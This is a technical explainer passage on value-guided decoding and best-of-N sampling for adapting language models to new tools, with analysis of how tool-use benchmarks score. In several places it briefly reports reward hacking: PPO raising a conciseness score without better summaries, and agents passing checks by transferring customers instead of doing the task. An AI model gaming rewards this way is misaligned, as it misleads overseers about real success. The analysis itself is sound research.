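Let T be the length of the output, m the computation the base model needs per token, and n the same for the guide or the reward model. Han and colleagues estimate the total computation as follows:

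| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | T² · m |
| Value Augmented Sampling | T² · (m + k · n) |
| Best-of-N | N · T² · (m + n) |

The square appears because the network processes each new token together with all the earlier ones. With k = 20 and a guide as large as the base model, guidance takes 21 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. Best-of-128 takes about 142 times as much if the reward model is a ninth of the base model's size, roughly the ratio in Han and colleagues' summarization tests. These figures agree with their claim that guidance saves at least sixfold. The measured gain on a single graphics processor was smaller, about 4.4 times, but this excludes the time best-of-128 needs to score its answers.

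A smaller guide adds much less computation. With a 1-billion-parameter guide for a 7-billion-parameter model, the same 20 candidates bring the total to only about four times that of ordinary sampling. If the guide needs a hundredth of the base model's computation per token, five candidates add just 5%. But the formulas don't count requests. A developer guiding a closed model has to send a new request after each token they choose, while best-of-N can get all its answers from one request.

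### Results on open models

Han and colleagues first tested the method on summarization, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model they had already fine-tuned for the task. They trained separately for three qualities: whether the article supports everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captures the main ideas, and whether it is concise. GPT-4 then compared pairs of summaries. The table shows the share of comparisons that Value Augmented Sampling won.

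| Opponent | Attribution | Main ideas | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 73% | 77% | 75% | 75% |
| PPO | 65% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| PPO with tree search | 62% | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| FUDGE | 59% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Best-of-128 | 50% | 48% | 49% | 49% |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for changing a model's weights. Guidance beat PPO on all three qualities and practically tied with best-of-128. It also beat FUDGE, but that result is weaker evidence for guiding by value, because FUDGE learned from human labels in the dataset while the value model learned from the reward.

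When the reward was for conciseness, PPO reached a higher reward than Value Augmented Sampling, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from Value Augmented Sampling. PPO had learned to raise the reward model's score in ways that did not improve the summaries, a failure known as reward hacking. This risk is smaller when adapting a model to a tool if the reward comes from checking the database instead of from a neural network's score.

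In a chat test with Llama 2 7B, guidance won 55% of comparisons against DPO (direct preference optimization), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It also did about as well as best-of-128. PPO did badly, but that is weak evidence for guidance because Han and colleagues could not get PPO to train stably, despite trying three implementations and over 20 settings. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter guide with a 1-billion-parameter one, the guided model still won 68% of comparisons with the unguided model, though the larger guide did better.

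They also tested whether training for chat had damaged an unrelated ability, answering medical multiple-choice questions. The unguided model got 33.8% right, the guided one 31.1% and the one trained with DPO 25.9%. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the unguided model had little ability to lose.

The value model's accuracy matters for all these results. Han and colleagues trained three versions on different amounts of data and measured each one's error on half-finished answers, using the average reward of ten completions as the true value.

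| Training examples | Mean squared error | Reward of guided model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

More data lowered the error and raised the reward, but not in proportion. The first 32,000 extra examples barely reduced the error, yet they raised the reward by more than the next 32,000 did. The table has only three points, too few to show where the gains would level off.

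Mudgal and colleagues had less success with guiding single tokens. It worked well for making answers longer, but did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. They got better results by sampling several continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeping the one with the highest predicted value, and repeating. In the length test, choosing among six continuations at a time did about as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. Their value model also worked on larger models from the same family without retraining, which would help a developer whose provider replaces the base model.

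### Trained on unguided text, used on guided text

The value model learns from text that the base model wrote alone, but during guided sampling it scores text that its own guidance has changed. In the hotel example, guidance might often lead to an argument order that the base model rarely chooses, so the training data would contain few calls like it. The value model also predicts how the call will turn out if the base model finishes it unaided, so its predictions are too low if guidance continues.

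This problem may explain why Han and colleagues got better results at a fixed β when they scored 10 or 20 candidates per token than when they scored 100 or 200. They suggest that a small k keeps the guided model close to the base model. Rare tokens also lead to unfamiliar text, where the value model's errors are likely to be larger, and with 200 candidates, there is a greater chance that one gets a mistakenly high score.

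In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) address the mismatch by training the value model in rounds. They sample four answers per prompt from the base model and train the value model on them. They then use the value model to guide the base model, collect the guided answers and train again. Their main experiments use two rounds.

The two-branch example from the previous section, where the base model rarely finds the high reward on the right branch, shows why a second round of training can help. With plain-value guidance at β = 5, the model goes right 44% of the time and, with guidance still on, succeeds in 89% of those cases. A second value model trained on these guided answers would learn a value of 0.89 for the right branch, and the model would then go right 98% of the time. With the soft value, it would go right only 84% of the time. The second round overshoots because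 the learned value doesn't account for how far guidance has to shift the base model to reach 89% success. Even so, the objective rises from 0.24 to 0.30, close to the maximum of 0.32.

In Liu and colleagues' chat test, a 1-billion-parameter guide steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GPT-4 preferred the guided answers to the unguided ones 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 72.5% for DPO. On summarization, the older guidance methods lost reward once they moved far enough from the base model, while the refined guide kept improving. This is consistent with the older value models failing on unfamiliar text, although using the plain value could cause a similar decline.

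The gain over Value Augmented Sampling comes from both a second round of training and more training answers per prompt. Liu and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a version of the method that samples whole blocks of text. In chat, Value Augmented Sampling reached a reward of about 2.7, the extra answers raised it to 2.8, and the second round raised it to 3.1. A third round added another 0.05. On summarization, the second round added only 0.05, half as much as the extra answers.

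They estimate that the method takes eight times as much training computation as Value Augmented Sampling. For a closed model, the second round would cost more than the first, because the developer would have to collect the new answers with token-by-token guidance, paying for a request at every step.

Hu and colleagues guide a token only when the base model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution. Entropy is the average of −log π0 over the tokens the model might draw, so it is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. For nearly all the models they tested, guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Guiding about 20% was usually enough to match best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Raising β sometimes made the answers much worse when they guided every token, but they could use a higher β with selective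 guidance.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the value model and to its conflict with the base model's preferences. They don't directly test the mismatch between training and use, and they trained their value models on existing datasets, not on the base model's answers. But if a developer trains on the base model's answers, intervening less often should keep the guided text closer to those answers. It could also save requests, because the base model can write several tokens between interventions.

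Uncertainty may be the wrong signal for when to guide a tool call. Hu and colleagues found that an entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked best across their models. In the `nights=` example, the entropy is at least 1.26, so the guide would switch on. In the earlier choice between "double", "twin" and "suite", the entropy is only 0.83, so the guide would stay off while the model wrote "double" two times out of three. Entropy may be even lower when a model unfamiliar with the hotel's software calls `reserve_room`. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that low-entropy tokens can greatly affect later text. The hotel would have to set the threshold using its own failed calls, and might need to guide nearly every token.

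## What counts as success on a new tool

A value model learns to predict whatever reward the developer trains it on, so the developer has to define success before training it. The definition could be as loose as "the call parses" or as strict as "the software ends up in the right state every time", and the same output can meet one definition but not another.

### One request, five checks

The home-search tool in ToolBench, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built for their 2023 paper, makes a convenient example. It has 15 functions. A program must set a location, choose between buying and renting, set criteria such as price, and finally submit the search. The model can read this order in the tool's documentation, part of which *ToolChain* (2023) reprints. Suppose a user wants a house in Austin with at least three bedrooms, for up to $400,000. With slightly simplified function names, the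 reference program is:

```
set_location("Austin")
set_buy_or_rent("buy")
select_home_type(["House"])
set_min_bedrooms(3)
set_max_price(400000)
search()
```

The table shows the results of five checks on this program and five variations on it. "Right functions" means the same functions as the reference, in any order. The final state is the set of criteria in the submitted search.

| Program | User gets the right search | Valid syntax | Right functions | Matches reference | Runs | Right final state |
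|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Maximum price of 40,000 | No | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Minimum price of 400,000 instead of a maximum | No | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Price set before bedrooms | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Price set before location | No | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimum price of 0 added | Yes | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

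A program that sets a limit of $40,000 passes three of the five checks. It parses, calls the right functions and runs without an error, but the user sees few houses or none.

Valid syntax is the weakest check, and current models rarely fail it. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited seven leading models and found that only 2.1% of failed calls broke the tool's declared format. The rest were well formed but contained wrong values, so a grammar constraint would not have prevented them.

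Matching a program against a reference catches a wrong price, but it also rejects a program that sets the same criteria in a different order. How often this happens depends on how strictly the developer compares the two. Running the program avoids this problem and still catches real ordering errors, but it misses a wrong price and can fail a correct call because a server is down.

Checking the final state gives the right verdict on every program in the table except the last. That program sets a minimum price of 0, which excludes no houses, but an exact comparison counts it as an extra criterion and wrongly fails the program. The check can also be too lenient, because it doesn't cover how the software reached the final state. If a hotel's model books a room without asking the guest to confirm, the database looks the same as if it had asked.

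Some benchmarks give partial credit with F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the program's criteria that are correct, recall is the share of the requested criteria that the program got right, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

With the $40,000 limit, two of the three criteria (house type and bedrooms) are right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. These scores are useful as a training signal because they distinguish a nearly correct search from nonsense, but the user still gets the wrong search.

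### Success on every attempt

Because sampling is random, a model may handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, distinguish two ways of counting repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. To estimate pass^k, they run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate

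pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. With ten runs and k = 8, a task scores 100% if all ten succeed, 20% if nine do and 2% if eight do.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

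This difference affects how much guidance can help. Suppose two models both succeed 20% of the time. One has a 20% chance on every request, while the other always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. With eight attempts and a perfect scorer, best-of-N would raise the first model to 83% and leave the second at 20%. A developer should therefore check pass@k before building a guide, and pass^k before releasing the guided model to customers.

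### How the main benchmarks score

ToolBench covers eight tools and scores each differently. For a weather service, the checker runs the first line that starts with `curl` and compares the response with the correct one, so an explanation before the call doesn't affect the score. For spreadsheets, the value and format of every cell must be right. When the task is to delete a favourite cat picture, the checker compares the text of the call with the reference, because the same deletion can't succeed twice.

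In home search, the checker first tests whether the program runs and then calculates F1 over the criteria. The results tables give a success rate, presumably the share of requests with a perfect F1, since nearly all the scores are whole numbers out of 100 requests. (A different benchmark, from the ToolLLM project, is also called ToolBench. It draws on more than 16,000 functions and does not include this task.)

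Whether a program runs can be a poor measure of success. On ToolBench's simulated household tasks, using that measure alone would have made an improvement look like a decline. Given only documentation, the open model LLaMA-30B wrote executable programs 78% of the time, but their similarity to the reference solutions averaged 0.3 out of 100. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model and added examples and instructions to its prompt, the share of executable programs fell to 16%, while similarity rose to 24.3.

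*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) relies more on matching. It parses each call into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the function and its arguments, and compares it with a reference without running anything, so differences in spacing don't matter. The grading instructions in *UniACE* (2026), which follow the current version, BFCL v4, require function names to match exactly, including capitals. Some arguments have several acceptable values. The leaderboard also tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none fits. In conversations with several turns, it checks the state of a simulated system after each turn, according to EvalScope's *BFCL v3* documentation.

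Tests of single tool calls no longer distinguish the best models from one another. *CaveAgent* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as close to the maximum score on 1,000 single-call tasks, which are scored by running the code and comparing results. Patil and colleagues found that memory and long sequences of decisions were still difficult.

τ-bench scores whole conversations. A language model plays the customer, and the agent (the model under test, with its tools) has to follow a written company policy. The reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain certain required facts, and otherwise 0. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can only do one or the other and prefers whichever saves more money. The agent must make the return, change nothing else and mention both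 "54.04" and "41.64", the savings from the two options. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not be sufficient for success, since an agent could process the return without the customer's consent.

τ²-bench, which Barres and others released in June 2025, added telecom tasks. In these, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the simulated customer can call tools too, much as a real one might while following advice from technical support. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the current version, followed in March 2026. Its banking tasks come with 698 company documents, and the agent often has to discover from them which tools exist. That makes it the closest of these benchmarks to a company's private software. Scoring still depends on whether the agent made the right changes to the database.

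At launch, GPT-5.2 scored highest on the banking tasks, at about 25%. It reached only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding the information was only part of the difficulty. Sierra later reported about 63 points of headroom, which implies a best score of about 37%. The independent tester Artificial Analysis has since listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

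LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas test agents on collections of tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Their tasks are more varied, and language models grade them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 results from these two benchmarks as well as BFCL v4 and τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts.

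| Benchmark | How it decides | Results reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database check and required text | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model checks claims in the answer | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Syntax tree and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model judges the whole attempt | 95 | 30.5% |

One wrong failure in τ²-bench came from a faulty answer key. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker expected "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (The paper counts this as a retail task, although it is clearly an airline task.) In a wrong pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the expected database was also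 unchanged.

LiveMCPBench's scores are also inconsistent. For each task, a language model writes a fresh list of criteria in one call and judges the attempt against them in a second. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent, based on MiniMax-M2.7, through the 95 tasks 23 times. Its score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

If every task had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. Tasks that always pass or always fail would lower that figure, so many individual tasks must pass or fail largely by chance. The experiment can't separate the agent's inconsistency from the judge's, because both ran again each time.

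The auditors propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which uses fixed checks of the final state wherever possible. A language model judges only things like the clarity of a reply, and cannot overturn a failed check. Experts agreed with 95.5% of its verdicts, and all 19 wrong verdicts were too strict. But its tasks differ from those of the other benchmarks and may be easier to grade, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The design would suit the hotel because it can look up a booking in its own database.

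### Exact match and F1 on cloud tools

ParamBench, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, shows how far two reasonable measures of success can diverge. It contains 1,022 tasks for 81 functions of cloud-networking software, with frozen function descriptions. Each task specifies the right function, so the model only has to fill in the arguments. An exact match requires every argument to be right, while F1 gives credit for each correct one.

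In one task, the user wants performance curves for a slow database from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The software uses universal time, so the correct start is 19:00 on the previous day. A model that copied the two times would write a valid call, but the software would return curves for a period eight hours too late. If the other two arguments were right, F1 would be 0.5 and exact match 0.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 31.7% on exact match and 76.1% on F1 without fine-tuning. The scores can differ this much because exact match requires every argument in a call to be right. A model that gets each argument right 76% of the time, independently of the others, will get all the arguments in a four-argument call right only 33% of the time.

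The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen-3.6-Plus beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 39.2% to 29.4% on exact match, but lost by 67.5% to 77.2% on F1. Exact match is more relevant for software that either carries out a call or doesn't, as long as the reference allows for equivalent values.

Yu and colleagues also tried reranking, a form of best-of-N. Qwen3-8B generated one call by always taking the most likely token and eight more by sampling. Just before each argument value, a small classifier called a probe used the model's hidden state to estimate the chance that the value would be correct. They scored each call by averaging these estimates. In some versions, they also combined arguments from different calls or dropped doubtful arguments.

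Reranking raised Qwen3-8B's exact match from 31.7% to 37.0% and its F1 from 76.1% to 79.5%. Across five models without fine-tuning, it raised exact match on ParamBench by 5.2 to 9.9 points. On ComplexFuncBench, another test of function calls, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

Outside developers can't use this method on a closed model, because the probe needs the model's hidden states. Log-probabilities were a poor substitute. On one set of calls from Qwen3-14B, choosing by the probe added 6.1 points of exact match and combining arguments added 7.5, while choosing by log-probability lowered the score. Log-probabilities did predict fairly well whether a single value was correct, scoring a correct value above a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 99% for the probe. A signal that is accurate on individual arguments can therefore still choose the wrong calls.

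### What "new" can mean

A tool can be new to a model, to its guide or only to the examples in its prompt. The mildest case is a new request, such as a search in Austin when the examples covered other cities. Home search goes further, because none of its ten examples uses exactly the same combination of functions as any of the 100 test requests. Xu and colleagues also left three of the 12 functions that set criteria out of every example, so a model must learn to use those from the documentation alone.

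Yu and colleagues tested on unseen tools by training on 57 of ParamBench's 81 functions and testing on the other 24. Their reranking gains show that a scorer can help with functions it never saw in training, at least when they come from the same field and presumably follow similar conventions. On a different benchmark, the probe ranked a correct value above a wrong one only 77% of the time. This suggests that a guide trained on the hotel's booking functions might also help with a new cancellation function, but probably not with the hotel's accounting software.

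It is much harder to establish whether a tool was absent from the model's original training data. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could choose the right function for the weather service without documentation, which suggests that the service was in its training data. Published benchmarks also lose their novelty. Home search has been public since 2023, so later models may have been trained on its functions and even its answers.

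Even a private tool is rarely new in every respect, because models are already more likely to generate some names for its functions than others. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used this tendency in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*. They gave a model a tool's description, had it generate 32 names, and renamed the tool to the one with the most close variants among the others. They renamed arguments the same way.

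With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time on one benchmark, up from 58.1%. Calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell by 80%. If the hotel's model keeps calling `reserve_room`, the hotel could give `create_booking` that name in the tool description and translate it back before running the call. This requires only text access and no guide. Part of what looks like unfamiliarity with a tool may therefore be unfamiliarity with its names. In *ToolPRM*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in their training data with random strings to stop models relying on memorized names.

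### What a fair test needs

A test of adaptation needs requests that were not used to build the guide. A value model trained on attempts at the test requests may memorize which answers succeed. Test data can also leak through a prompt. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew all results for one agent because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test. To claim that a guide works on new functions or tools, a developer must hold those out too.

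The guided model should also compete with the same model under a good prompt. On home search, Xu and colleagues raised GPT-4 from 76.6% to 98% with general instructions and three relevant examples, and GPT-3.5 reached 80% with three examples. A guide that raised GPT-4 from 77% to 90% would therefore do worse than the prompt. Prompting can matter even more when the problem is format. In Yu and colleagues' adaptation of BFCL, GPT-5.4 scored only 5.7% without examples because it often failed to write calls that the checker could parse. With three examples, it scored 61.6%.

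Guidance and best-of-N should be compared at the same budget. If guidance uses 20 times as much computation as one ordinary answer, best-of-N should get as many attempts as that computation allows. The comparison should preferably cover several budgets, since the number of candidates can change the result. With 13 candidate calls per task, reranking lowered a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's exact match on BFCL from 76.4% to 75.5%. With 49 candidates, it raised the score from 76.1% to 77.7%. For a closed model, the comparison should also include the number of requests and the money spent.

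Small tests need repeated runs. A model that succeeds on 80 of 100 requests has a standard error of 4 points, so a lead of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Training adds variation too. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with three different random seeds, reranking raised the resulting models' ParamBench scores by 3.4, 5.8 and 10.2 points. Running both methods on the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because the developer can focus on the requests where only one method succeeds.

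Finally, developers should judge success by a different measure from the reward that trained the guide. A guide can learn to exploit flaws in its reward, whether that reward is a neural network's score or a fixed check with a loophole. For example, a guide trained on τ²-bench's reward for the two returns could learn to transfer the customer to a human, and its benchmark score would improve. A developer can train on the automatic check and have people review a sample of the final conversations, including some that passed. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, such review took about 11 minutes per task.

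## The 2024 experiment that taught GPT-3.5 a home-search tool

In the token-by-token experiments described so far, the researchers had the weights of the models they guided, so they could have retrained them instead. Han and colleagues also ran one test, using ToolBench's home-search tool, on GPT-3.5, which they could not retrain themselves because OpenAI offered it only through its interface.

### The task and the guide

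The prompt described all 15 functions and stated the order in which a program must call them, starting with the location. It ended with "Action:", after which GPT-3.5 had to write the program.

*A Pathway to Safer, Personalized and Aligned Foundation Models*, a set of slides by co-author Agrawal (2024), includes one of the requests. The user wants to buy a townhouse, mobile home or co-op with 4 rooms in Pittsburgh for up to $1,385,000. The correct program has six lines, one of which sets the number of bedrooms to 4, although the user said "rooms".

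To train the guide, Han and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers to 8,000 requests and scored each one as a success or a failure. They then trained Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to predict whether an unfinished program would succeed. ToolBench has only 10 worked examples and 100 test requests for home search, so nearly all of the 8,000 requests must have come from elsewhere. They may have come from templates, since Xu and colleagues made 1,800 training samples for home search with a script that filled in cities, prices and other details in 100 templates.

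During generation, the interface returned log-probabilities for GPT-3.5's five most likely next tokens, the maximum at the time according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). The guide predicted a value for each token. The method then added the token with the highest combined score (log-probability plus β times the predicted value) to the program, without random sampling.

Under this rule, the guide chooses another token over GPT-3.5's most probable one when β times the difference in their values is larger than the difference in their log-probabilities. Suppose GPT-3.5 has written `set_` at the start of the program and gives `buy` a probability of 60% and `location` 35%, so their log-probabilities differ by 0.54. A program that starts with `set_buy_or_rent` breaks the order rule and will fail, so `buy` has a value of 0. If `location` has a value of 0.3, the guide will choose it whenever β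 is above 1.8.

### The results

Han and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with no worked example in the prompt and with one. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Prompt | Unguided | Guided | Gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 17.4% | 27.9% | 10.5 points | 13% |
| One example | 62.8% | 84.5% | 21.7 points | 58% |

The paper's text gives the improvement with an example as 22.3%, but the table shows an increase of 21.7 points, or 35% in relative terms.

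The worked example helped far more than the guide did. It added 45 points to GPT-3.5's score without the guide and 57 points with it. Xu and colleagues had found much the same with StarCoder, an open model for writing code, whose home-search score rose from 7% to 82% with three examples. General instructions about how to write the code, given on their own, lowered GPT-4's score from 76.6% to 72.7%. An example contains a complete program in the right order, so it can prevent several common mistakes at once.

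The guide gains twice as many points with the example, probably in part because the example brings more of the correct tokens into GPT-3.5's top five, where the guide can choose them.

Another reason could be that Han and colleagues use the plain value. Consider an early choice between a token that ruins the program and one that doesn't. The bad token has a value of 0, and the good one has a value close to the model's overall success rate, which is about 0.17 without the example and 0.63 with it. At β = 2, an accurate guide would multiply the good token's odds by only 1.4 without the example, but by 3.5 with it, so it changes the odds least when the model is most likely to fail. With the soft value, the factors would be 2.1 and 5.0. Han and colleagues don't report the β they used for this test, so the real factors may be quite different.

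The guide was far from ideal. If every request had a 17.4% chance of success, exact reweighting at β = 2 would raise the rate to 61%. Either the value model made many mistakes or GPT-3.5 had almost no chance on many of the requests, and probably both were true.

### Missing details

Han and colleagues don't report how many requests they tested or how much the results varied between runs. Their last appendix covers only how GPT-4 judged answers in other experiments. The instructions in the project's code repository, idanshen's *Value Augmented Sampling*, are for a different test, where a small model guides Llama 2 7B in dialogue.

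ToolBench's test set has 100 requests, and *TOOLVERIFIER* (2024) reports the same number for its tests on this task. But a single run over 100 requests can only produce whole percentages, not 17.4%. If all four results are shares of the same number of pass-or-fail attempts, the smallest number that fits is 258, with 45, 72, 162 and 218 successes.

Han and colleagues may have averaged several runs over a smaller set or made their own test set. In that case, the test requests could resemble the training requests more than ToolBench's would. Xu and colleagues made sure that no combination of functions appeared in both their home-search tests and their training data, but it isn't clear that Han and colleagues did the same.

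The size of the test matters mostly for the smaller gain, the one without an example. Assuming the guided and unguided runs are independent, that gain would be nearly three times its standard error with 258 separate requests, but 1.8 times with 100, which could be chance. The gain with an example would be at least 3.6 times its standard error at either size.

Han and colleagues also don't explain how they made GPT-3.5 continue from a token the guide had chosen. They could have pasted the unfinished program into the prompt after "Action:" and asked for one more token, but a chat model might have started again or commented on the program instead. This would also have been slow, because the Pittsburgh program is perhaps 60 tokens long and would have needed about 60 requests, each containing the descriptions of all 15 functions.

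### From four numbers to a general claim

A workshop version of *Value Augmented Sampling* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as aligning a closed model "on learning to use a new API tool". Agrawal's slide has the heading "Teaching GPT-3.5 how to use new API tools", in the plural. The full paper's abstract presents the method as a way to adapt closed models in general. The four success rates support that general claim only if several premises hold, and the evidence for those premises varies a lot.

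The best-supported premise is that the guide made GPT-3.5 better at this tool. When the prompt included an example, the gain was too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. The remaining doubt is about the baseline, because if unguided GPT-3.5 wrote its programs by random sampling, part of the gain may come from always taking the highest-scoring token. The cleanest control would be to run the same token-by-token procedure with β set to 0, which would also show any effect of pasting the unfinished program into the prompt.

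The method is worth using only if simpler methods also do worse, and the experiment provides very little evidence that they do. The most obvious alternative is to add more examples to the prompt. Xu and colleagues got 80% from GPT-3.5 with three examples and no guide, only 4.5 points below the guided result with one example. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different test requests, so a direct comparison could favor either method. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a slightly older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 97% with three examples, so a developer could have gained more by switching models.

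Han and colleagues compared guidance with best-of-128 on summarization and chat, but they didn't compare it with best-of-N here. Best-of-N might have matched the guide with very few attempts. If each attempt had a 62.8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, two attempts would include a correct program 86% of the time. Without an example, two attempts would include one 32% of the time. Both figures are slightly above the guided results. They are optimistic, because some requests are harder than others and a second attempt at a hard one will often fail too. The developer would also need a way to recognize the correct program, but the value model could score finished programs. A single call to OpenAI could return both attempts.

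ToolBench scores a home search against a reference program, so a developer who scores 8,000 attempts this way already has the correct program for each request and could train a model on those programs directly. OpenAI was already selling fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 at the time, but Han and colleagues don't compare guidance with it.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning would have been a strong alternative to guidance. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B on their template data for all eight ToolBench tools, and its home-search score rose from 0% to 85% without any examples in the prompt. Even Pythia 1B might have learned to write the programs without GPT-3.5. This is far from certain, since the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B, without fine-tuning, scored only 4% with three examples. Guidance makes more sense when the developer can tell whether a call worked but can't easily write the correct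 call, for example when users report whether they got the result they wanted.

The claim also depends on the tool being new. It was probably new to GPT-3.5, because OpenAI trained the model on text from before Xu and colleagues published the benchmark in 2023. But the guide had trained on thousands of programs for the same 15 functions. The experiment is therefore evidence that a guide can help with new requests for a tool it has trained on. A developer with a different tool would probably need to collect attempts and train another guide.

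The weakest premise is that the results would hold for other tools and other closed models. Han and colleagues tested only one of each, and home search is an easy case for guidance. Its programs are short, the prompt lists every function, and it is clear whether a program has succeeded. In a long customer-service conversation, the value model would have to predict how a token would affect replies and tool results several turns later. Guidance also has less room to improve a stronger model. GPT-4 failed only 3% of home searches when given three examples, so even a perfect guide could raise its success rate by at most 3 percentage points.

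### Which errors a guide could fix

The guide can correct a mistake only if the right token is among GPT-3.5's top five and the value model scores it above the others. The success rates don't show which mistakes the guide corrected.

Many home-search mistakes probably meet both conditions. If GPT-3.5 tends to write an explanation before the code, the guide can prevent this at the first token. Calling `set_buy_or_rent` before `set_location`, or setting a minimum price instead of a maximum, also depends on one or two tokens. The Pittsburgh request is subtler because GPT-3.5 might take "4 rooms" to mean something other than four bedrooms. If the 8,000 attempts included similar requests, though, the guide could learn the tool's convention from which programs failed.

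Prices are harder because GPT-3.5 writes a number like 1385000 as several tokens, and the value model has to check each one against the request. A billion-parameter model can probably learn to do this, but less reliably than it learns the order of the functions, which is the same in every program.

The guide can't fix some other errors. Once a program has set the price before the location, every continuation fails because the guide can't undo the mistake. An accurate value model therefore gives all five candidates a value of 0, and GPT-3.5 continues as if it were unguided. The guide also can't supply the city if the user forgets to name it.

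Changing the tool would also cause trouble. If the company renames a function, the developer can correct the prompt in a minute, but the value model may give the new name a low score until it has trained on new attempts.

### Later work

Newer models replaced GPT-3.5 long ago, and there appears to be no published replication of the experiment on a closed model. The abstract of the lead author's master's thesis, *Future of Personalized, Aligned Language Models* (Han, 2025), repeats the claim that the method can adapt models available only through an interface, but mentions no new test of it.

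Some later researchers have guided open models several tokens at a time. In dialogue and summarization, Liu and colleagues found that choosing among blocks of tokens worked about as well as guiding each token, or better. Guiding single tokens took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as guiding blocks of four. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also argues for blocks, because an imperfect value model has more chances to introduce compounding errors if it scores every token. For a developer using a closed model, blocks would also reduce the number of requests needed per program.

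## Reweighting with a second language model or a fixed bias

A value model usually has to process each candidate token in context before the developer can choose one. Without a value model, a developer can still change the next-token probabilities by copying the effect of fine-tuning from a small open model, training a small model to correct the closed one, or adding the same bias to the logits at every step. Like a value model, each of these methods multiplies the base model's probability for a token by some factor.

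### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use two copies of a small open model. They fine-tune one for the task and leave the other as it was. At each step, both copies and the base model read the same text, and the developer combines their logits:

guided logits = base logits + (tuned copy's logits − untuned copy's logits)

This method multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of the tuned copy's probability to the untuned copy's, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. Suppose the hotel fine-tunes a small model on correct calls to `create_booking`. For a guest who wants twin beds, fine-tuning changes the small model's probability of "double" from 50% to 10%, "twin" from 30% to 80%, and "suite" from 20% to 10%. The factors are 0.2, 2.7 and 0.5, so the base model's 67%, 24% and 9% become 16%, 79% and 5%. Where fine-tuning made no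 difference, the factors are all 1 and the base model's probabilities stay the same.

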